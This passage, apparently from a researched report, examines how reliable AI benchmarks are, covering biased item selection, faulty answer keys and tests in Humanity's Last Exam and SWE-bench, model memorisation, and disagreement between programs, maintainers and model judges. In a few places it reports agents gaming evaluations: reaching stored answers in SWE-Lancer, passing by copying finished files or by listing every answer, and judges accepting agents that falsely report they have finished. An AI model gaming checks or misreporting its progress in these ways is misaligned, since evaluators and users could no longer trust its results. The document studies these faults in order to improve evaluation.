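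Exam designers call a question biased when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), whose results Li summarises, looked for such questions by comparing descendants of Llama and of Alibaba's Qwen with matching total scores. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one family. The researchers then used two features of the questions to predict which family each would favour. By choosing questions using these predictions, they could turn a near-tie on two benchmarks into a lead of six to eleven points for either family.

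That experiment shows how much a deliberate choice of items can change a ranking. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did the reverse and kept the half of each benchmark that least favoured particular model families. They preserved the mix of topics and difficulty and compared the result with random halves that had the same mix.

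The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.95, but the order of models with similar scores changed much more. Zheng and Yang looked at pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other on the full benchmark. In four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of these pairs switched order, compared with 11–25% for random halves. In the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third switched either way.

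No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the original tests didn't all favour the same one, such as Llama. When two language models classified the items by content, no type of question reliably explained the differences either, so a designer probably can't find these items by reading them. Zheng and Yang don't claim that their reduced benchmarks are more valid than the originals, since an item may favour a family because that family's models are better at something the benchmark should test.

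Zheng and Yang didn't select items by model failure, and like Lee and colleagues they studied open-weight models, mostly older or smaller than the current leaders. Their work does identify a way for panel bias to arise. If a panel includes many Llama models, its votes will tend to remove items on which Llama models outperform their rivals. Such a filter could change the order of two close competitors while leaving most of the leaderboard intact.

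Direct tests on leading commercial models are scarce. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese conversations, used models to write and filter its questions. Its designers worried about the opposite bias, that models would do better on questions from their own family. But Claude models scored significantly lower on questions Claude had written, and Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. The designers say they can't rule out remaining effects of the filter, because the filtering models and the tested models share training lineage.

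### Separating the voters from the models they rank

Zheng and Yang also used a safeguard that benchmark designers could adopt. They split the models' owners, the people or organisations that had released them, into two groups. They used results from one group's models to choose which items to keep, scored the other group's models on those items, and then swapped the groups. This ensured that no model was scored on items chosen using results from its own owner's models.

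This removes the own-vote penalty completely, but it may not remove the penalty from the votes of related models. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and release the result, so owners in different groups may have nearly identical models. Li raises this as an open question. Dividing models by base model would be safer, where developers disclose it.

The method is also awkward for a public leaderboard, because the two groups are tested on different items and only models in the same group can be compared fairly. If OpenAI's models are in one group and Google's are in the other, the benchmark can't rank them against each other. A designer could avoid this by selecting items using only models that won't appear on the leaderboard, but those would probably be weaker than the leading models, and selecting with weaker models makes the benchmark easier.

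An easier step is to disclose the filtering, as OpenAI did when it released FrontierScience, a set of science problems at Olympiad and research level. OpenAI said it had discarded tasks that its internal models got right, and so expected the benchmark to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". Its GPT-5.2 still came first, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. If the bias extended to GPT-5.2, the benchmark probably understated its lead. A rival's lead over an OpenAI model would have been harder to interpret, because part of it could have come from the selection.

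Readers who know that OpenAI's models took part can infer the likely direction of the bias but not its size. Li recommends that designers name the panel members and their families, state the exact filtering rule, including how it handles ties, and keep each member's result on every item. They should also report whether the published scores come from the same answers used to filter the items. If designers release those results along with the discarded items, anyone can leave out one company's votes, filter the pool again, and check whether the ranking changes.

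## What experts find when they re-check the items

Filtering experiments can show that the surviving items are harder for models, but someone has to work through the items again to find out whether the models or the answer keys are wrong. Several groups have done this for Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark with longer tasks. They report error rates from 5% to 59%, and much of that spread comes from differences in which items they sampled and what they counted as an error.

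### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent called Crow together with independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. Research supported about half, and the verdict on roughly a fifth depended on interpretation.

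FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers on the incentives for question writers, who needed questions that models failed and could meet that requirement with a wrong answer key. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also cites the brief reviews as a cause.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives lower figures, including the 15.4% estimate for the whole public exam mentioned earlier. Before the release, students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. When a student suspected an error, the organisers discussed it with the student and the question's writer until they all agreed. The organisers then looked for similar faults elsewhere in the exam, such as answers that depended on rounding, and repeated the exercise with 200 new questions. A sample of that size has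 a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

The organisers report a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several experts reviewed each question. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% when the organisers counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected. That rule accounts for about seven of the eleven percentage points between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, though the two groups didn't check exactly the same questions.

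Neither rule is obviously right. Counting every objection catches errors that only one specialist can see. The organisers say that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. But this rule also includes the reviewers' own mistakes. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, about 14% of sound questions will draw at least one objection.

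They also say that some answers come from the writers' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair reply to an audit based on published papers, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether some answer keys are right, which is a serious weakness in a public exam.

### A wrong answer key, worked through

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a larger "target" model decides whether to accept it. The chance of acceptance depends on the probability that each model gives the token:

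chance of acceptance = min(1, target probability / draft probability)

If the draft model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the target model gives it 0.2, the target accepts it half the time. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the target accepts every token.

The official answer was "less than 1". The question's writer had reasoned that a graphics chip runs different routines for the two roles, which produces slightly different numbers. That can happen on a real machine, but the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 1.

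In both the entrance test and the finished exam, a model would have failed this question by applying the formula correctly and passed it by making the writer's mistake. A single wrong key can therefore produce both false rejects and false accepts.

Other faults were in the questions themselves. One chemistry problem gave inconsistent molecular masses, so it had no valid solution until the researchers corrected them.

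### What repairing the exam did to scores

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which helped identify answer keys to check more closely. Alibaba's experts then approved a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

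The experts approved 668 questions. For questions that seemed fixable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or because settling them would take more specialised knowledge.

These numbers don't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong. Some of the 1,143 revised questions had faults only in the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The published scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. If scores changed only on questions whose text or answer the researchers edited, then

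gain on the full exam = share of questions edited × gain on the edited questions

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full exam and 38.04 on the edited questions, which implies that the researchers edited about 26% of the questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These estimates are well above the organisers' 15.4%, but an edit may only correct a badly formatted formula, and the scores cover only text questions.

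| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
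| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the order of the seven stayed the same, except that two that had tied separated. The faults mostly made all the models look weaker. Zhai and colleagues warn that faulty questions also distort comparisons between models, and the faults did exaggerate some gaps. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

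Part of the gain may come from how the researchers found the errors. They used models to look for suspicious answer keys, so they were more likely to notice a wrong key when the models disagreed with it than when the models made the same mistake. Models also suggested some of the repairs. However, human experts made the final decisions, and four of the six other models gained more than Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max.

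### The tasks that o3 kept failing

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the code that the bug report didn't specify. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for features that the report didn't describe. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

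An example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of how software is organised. A user reported that the program ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold, and asked for the diagrams to show them. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests begin by importing a function with that name.

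The name get_annotation doesn't appear in the bug report. If a model solves the problem with a function called read_type_hint, the test file crashes on its opening lines, before checking any diagrams, and the model fails. An engineer who had seen only the report would probably fail too.

The wide test comes from SymPy. In one bug report, a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts, sometimes missed the solution zero. The human fix dealt with this report and two others, so its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the model only this one. Models often fix that bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

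The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. But o3 passed those tasks consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can produce. Any faults in them are more likely to be tests that accept bad solutions, which an audit of failures would miss.

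OpenAI had a stake in the result because it was auditing tasks that its own model had failed. But anyone can easily check its examples by comparing the bug reports with the tests.

In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. The figure would be 10% if that share also applied to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

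OpenAI's estimate is higher both because it examined more tasks and because its reviewers found faults in a larger share of them. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 tasks would contain about 48 faulty ones, just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain were trying to set an upper limit and judged strictly. For example, they rejected a task because its report mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's reviewers may have found more faults because at least six of them checked each task, and hidden requirements are easy to overlook.

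### Solutions that models had memorised

If 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on the full benchmark.

One of these tasks comes from Django. Its tests require a parameter called edit_only that the bug report doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, and that it would include the parameter. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are common in training data, so a model may have learned the original programmers' solution during training.

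OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and 15 turns to try to elicit similar details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One model judge rated how much each of the three models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the bug report for at least some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced the details of a task's bug report and the corrected line of code from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so it's unclear from this evidence how much memorisation raised the scores.

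The faulty tests make the problem worse. A model that wasn't trained on the fix can still pass a well-designed task by working out a solution, but to pass the Pylint task it would have to guess the name get_annotation, which a model that has memorised the fix can reproduce. Some of the hardest tasks in the benchmark may therefore distinguish models more by their training data than by their programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

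### SWE-Bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models had reached 80.3%. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI reviewed these 286 tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether a vague instruction would be clear to someone who knew the project. A researcher then read their reports and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automatic analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

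OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter. It is still much closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified, because the filter covered every task, not only those a model had failed.

The audit also looked for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This fault is harder for an agent to notice than tests that reject a good solution, which it can quickly discover by running them, because it has to imagine a bad solution that nobody has submitted.

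Models can pass some "broken" tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14.4 points. Tests that are too easy account for at most about 9.4 of those points. The rest must come from tasks where the engineers saw a different main fault, such as an overly strict test. The model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the task. OpenAI's check found less memorisation here than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

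### Faults that raise scores

Audits that start from failed responses mostly find false rejects. To find false accepts, auditors have to check responses that passed, or try to pass without doing the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) did this for AI agent benchmarks and found large errors of both kinds.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
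| τ-bench (customer service) | Accepts trivial results, including empty responses | 38% too high |
| τ-bench | Lets an agent list every possible answer | 40% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests too few unusual cases | 31% too high |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | Checks stopped working when websites changed | 28% too low on tasks in the Chrome browser |

In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, agents could reach the stored answers and score 100% without solving any tasks. The paper also criticises SWE-bench Verified for having too few tests. So the same benchmark can reject good code on one task and accept bad code on another, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

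The paper turns these findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover whether the task is set up properly, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and what the designers disclose. When the researchers applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' abilities by 33%.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, shows how designers use the checklist. They keep the final test data away from the agent, and a separate agent computes the score with standard code so that the first agent can't grade itself. Another agent checks the record of each attempt for cheating. Going through the checklist also led the designers to state that they had no comparison with human researchers.

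### How the faults got in

In Humanity's Last Exam, keeping only the questions that models failed probably increased the share of wrong answer keys, as the earlier formula predicts.

The repaired exam offers some support for this. After the corrections, all seven models scored higher on the edited questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on the edited questions and 43.3% overall. One would expect this gap if some of the edited questions were fairly easy and had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong.

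The evidence is indirect. The models that screened the questions in 2024 were much weaker than these and might have failed the corrected versions too. The full exam also still contains the 689 uncertain questions, and any wrong keys among them would lower the overall score. A better test would check the answer keys for a random sample of all 70,000 attempts, including questions that the models got right.

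Brief reviews then let many of the wrong keys stay, so selection and weak review aren't really competing explanations here.

SWE-bench's designers didn't select tasks that models failed, so its faults need a different explanation. OpenAI points to where the tests came from. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for every other acceptable fix, as a benchmark's tests must. The faults therefore come partly from choosing tasks that were cheap to grade.

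Selecting tasks that models fail would still have raised the share of faulty ones. In a "hard" version of SWE-bench Verified made up of the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, 59.4% of the tasks would have been faulty, while the share in the full set could be as low as 16.4%. Each of the 138 tasks had already passed a review by three developers.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that benchmark designers suffer from the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a solution to think its details are obvious. This seems a better explanation than carelessness for what those developers missed. A reviewer who has just read a fix containing get_annotation could easily fail to notice that the bug report leaves the name out.

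### Using models to check benchmarks

Human audits are expensive. OpenAI's engineers did at least 828 separate reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-Bench Pro. Models can now do much of the initial search for faults at very low cost.

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software set-up, and asks it to look for contradictions between them. Checking 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, or about 30 cents each. At that rate, a first pass over all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $220.

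BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's designers confirmed all of them. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. One task required the model to list drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grading program searched for drug names such as Foscarnet, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

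Tu and colleagues checked what such a tool misses by comparing its findings with corrections that experts had independently made to part of BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The experts had fixed 24 separate problems. Five models together identified 20 of them exactly, while Claude Opus 4.6 on its own identified 13.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. It flagged both the Pylint and SymPy tasks without access to OpenAI's article. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

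The rate varied widely by subject. The tool reported major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. Mathematics tasks usually have a numerical answer and a simple grader, so less can go wrong. Choosing tasks that are easy to grade may therefore make items more reliable as well as reduce grading costs, although mathematics may also be easier for a model to audit.

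These percentages come from a model's judgements, and people have confirmed only a small part of them. Wang and colleagues compared the tool's results with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The tool found 14 of them, and on the same tasks it also made ten reports that didn't exactly match a known problem. Some of these may be real faults that the maintainers missed, but a person would need to check them.

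One person can now do a useful audit. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests in Terminal-Bench 2 covered each task. Claude gave low ratings to 15 tasks. The blogger judged two of these to be false alarms, lacked the expertise to assess three, and found real problems in the other ten. The benchmark's designers had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each task.

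In the lowest-rated task, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. Copies of the finished files were already in a folder that the agent could read. The tests checked only the contents of the files, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files across.

When an audit finds such faults, jonathanpgabor wants designers to release small corrective updates, as software developers do, and rerun models only on the tasks that changed. A reader who maintains benchmarks replied that this is difficult because companies withdraw old models, so nobody can rerun them, and because a test that keeps changing is less useful for comparing results over time.

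## The same work graded by programs, by people and by models

An audit can show that a test is faulty, but not how often a careful person would disagree with its results. Researchers measure that by grading the same responses in more than one way. METR has done this twice for software, and other groups have compared people's grades with those from programs and model judges on tasks such as shopping online or editing files.

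### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent couldn't see the tests that came with the human solutions. It passed them in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

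METR's staff then chose one run per task at random and judged whether the project could merge, or adopt, the code without much more work. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and reviewed 15 submissions. None was ready to merge, although four had passed every test.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
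| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these five problems. Submissions that passed the tests were much more likely to have the main function right, which is what the tests check, but they were about as likely as those that failed to have the remaining problems.

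METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four pieces of code that passed the tests, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole task. The code may therefore have saved a programmer most of the work, but neither the full marks from the tests nor the zero from the review reflects this. The repair times are rough guesses, though, by people who hadn't written the original solutions.

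Four submissions is also a very small sample. If half of all test-passing code were ready to merge, all four would still be rejected about one time in 16.

METR's setup could bias the result in either direction. METR took only tasks for which the original programmer had written good tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary work, which would help the agent. But the agent could have done worse because the two projects have strict rules on documentation and formatting that many software teams don't have, and because METR used a fairly basic agent.

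### Maintainers review SWE-bench solutions

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI submissions covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models had written the code, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

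The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each submission. METR asked them to accept each one or request changes, as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68%, although the projects had already merged them all. They judged about 85% of the human solutions to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change. Even experts reviewing code for their own project are therefore noisy graders.

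METR allowed for this by treating the human acceptance rate as full marks:

normalised merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted solution / 0.68

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers accept its solutions to 24%. Maintainers accept 68% of human solutions, so the model's normalised merge rate is 24 / 0.68, or 35%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human solutions pass the tests. Normalising therefore shrinks the gap between the two grades from 36 percentage points to 25.

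Across the five models, the test score was 24.2 points higher than the normalised merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted merge rate. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly two in five of the AI solutions that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human ones.

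METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 reviews and has a standard error of about seven points. The gap would still be large if the true figure were 55% (about 16 points) or 81% (about 30 points). The maintainers may also have recognised some human solutions, since that code is in their projects. This would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the AI solutions look worse.

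Some rejections were only about style, but in others the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The share of solutions that maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them but being rejected for poor code quality, which counted as a clear improvement in the test score.

The choice of grader also matters to forecasters. METR converted both sets of grades into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

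There is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, and it doesn't settle whether tests are becoming more or less misleading. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction.

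METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on new code. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with models from late 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

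### How 1 in 27 fits with 59.4%

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks. They judged a failed solution valid in only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found serious faults, mostly tests that could reject valid solutions, in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

The two samples were very different. OpenAI examined tasks that its o3 model kept failing, which is where overly strict tests should be most common. METR's 31 solutions came from a pilot and a later check, and weren't a random sample. With one case in 27, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

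OpenAI and METR also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some valid solution, whether or not a model had written one, while METR's maintainers judged the solutions that had failed. If a hidden test requires a function name that isn't in the bug report, and the agent also misunderstands the bug, OpenAI would count the task as faulty, but METR would not count the agent's solution as wrongly rejected.

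Suppose 100 solutions fail, 60 of them on tasks with faulty tests. If 15 of those 60 fix the bug, and maintainers would merge 6 of the 15, METR's method would count 6 solutions as wrongly rejected. A benchmark can therefore have many faulty tests even when few of the failed solutions deserve to be merged.

METR's main result changes little if the rate really is 3.7%. Applying that rate to all the failed solutions reduces the 24-point gap to about 22 points. At 19%, the gap would be about 12 points, so faulty tests could explain at most around half of the original gap.

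### A program that fails good work

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) compared a grading program with people and found the opposite bias. The benchmark tests agents that use online tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. For each task, an agent first completes a similar request on the real services. The program then checks whether later agents produce the same effects, such as retrieving a year of share prices. It does not grade their final answers.

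Annotators reviewed all 750 results from one model and gave 975 verdicts:

| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes it | 488 | 26 |
| Program fails it | 230 | 231 |

Human graders confirmed 94.9% of the passes the program gave but overturned half of its fails. They passed 74% of the cases and the program passed 53%, so the automatic score understated the model's success by 21 percentage points.

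Part of the reason is that the benchmark replays recorded responses from the online services so every model faces the same conditions. If an agent makes a call the recorded run didn't make, it gets an error, even when the call would have worked. The program may also fail an agent for using an equivalent tool that isn't on its list. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds.

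Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is, because two graders who pass most responses will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The program and the people agreed on 74% of verdicts. Chance alone would produce 51% agreement, so kappa is 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's higher figure, 0.76, is a different statistic that measures how much the annotators agreed with one another about the program's verdicts.

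The SWE-bench tests are too lenient because they don't check much of what maintainers care about, while this program is too strict because it requires details that people don't.

Kamiński and colleagues also tried adding a model judge, which could overturn a failed check if the agent had achieved the same effect with another tool. Four judges overturned only 4.9–5.7% of 4,500 failed checks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the annotators' results, because one run can involve several checks, but the judge seems unlikely to recover most of the good runs that the program marks as failed. They left the judge off for their published scores.

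### How rubric grading works

Some requirements are hard to test with a program, such as whether code is readable or whether an online order is what the customer wanted. Designers can put these requirements into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A model judge then scores a response against each criterion instead of giving one overall impression.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, applies this method to the question METR asked maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who also set out what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets.

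Programs check as many of the criteria as possible. They run the project's tests, look for changes to unrelated files, and confirm that the agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code. Models judge qualities such as readability. Another model adjusts the tests to fit harmless choices in the agent's code, such as the name of a function, which addresses the most common fault OpenAI found in its first audit.

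In one task, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 calls it for the first line of a long warning but prints the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It fails the rubric because a later change to LOG_WARNING wouldn't affect the lines printed directly.

Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If its settings were the same each time, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50. Cognition's announcement emphasises the 13.4%, which reflects the choice of the hardest third of the tasks as well as the stricter grading. The maintainers wrote the criteria but didn't grade the same solutions themselves, so we can't tell from these scores how closely the rubrics match their decisions.

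Rubrics still take experts' time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all. At the rate of almost $100 an hour that GPQA paid its experts, that would be about $600,000. Part of the work was testing the rubric. The task's author wrote a deliberately bad solution that might pass, a good but unusual one that might fail, and four of different quality to see whether their scores were well spread out.

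### Rubrics written by a model

A cheaper approach is to have a model write the rubric too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which grades agents that carry out tasks on websites. It works in several steps:

1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone. When one step both wrote and applied the criteria, the model tended to fit them to what the agent had done.
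2. It picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, so that it doesn't have to search through a long run all at once.
3. It compares the agent's claims with those screenshots and awards points. If the task is to buy organic blueberries or, when there are none, ordinary ones, it ignores whichever criterion doesn't apply.
4. It looks for harmful extras, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for, and then decides whether the user's goal was met.

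Early rubrics often included unstated requirements or took points off several times for a single mistake. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

The verifier grades how well the agent worked separately from whether it succeeded. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in to buy it may get full marks for its work and fail on the outcome. Designers have to decide which of the two their benchmark should measure.

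On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, the verifier accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. It agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.53–0.57), but this is only moderate agreement.

Changing the judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. The judge supplied with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and the smaller Fara-7B 74.6%. Another judge, the Universal Verifier, gave them 71.0% and 37.9%. The GPT-5 agent scored higher with both judges, but its lead grew from 16 points to 33.

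An expert took three weeks and 32 experiments, each scored against human labels, to develop the verifier. An AI research agent given the expert's design principles and code, but not the prompts, reached about 70% of the expert's result in roughly a day. Starting from the expert's best version, the agent improved on it. Models can therefore do some of the work of building a judge, but in both cases the agent needed human labels to find out whether a change had helped.

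### Why model judges are often too lenient

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that use websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,019 recorded runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time.

On a harder subset of 284 runs, it matched only 69.7%. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have done about as well. Sun and colleagues drew this subset mostly from runs on which the annotators disagreed, so the result is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on ordinary runs.

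When the judges were wrong, they accepted a failed run about three times as often as they rejected a successful one. They relied heavily on the agent's written account of what it was doing. Removing that text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed 5–7%, about as many as running the same judge again on the same evidence (6–9%). An agent that wrongly reports that it has finished can therefore often pass, even when the screenshots show that it hasn't.

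Adding more judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

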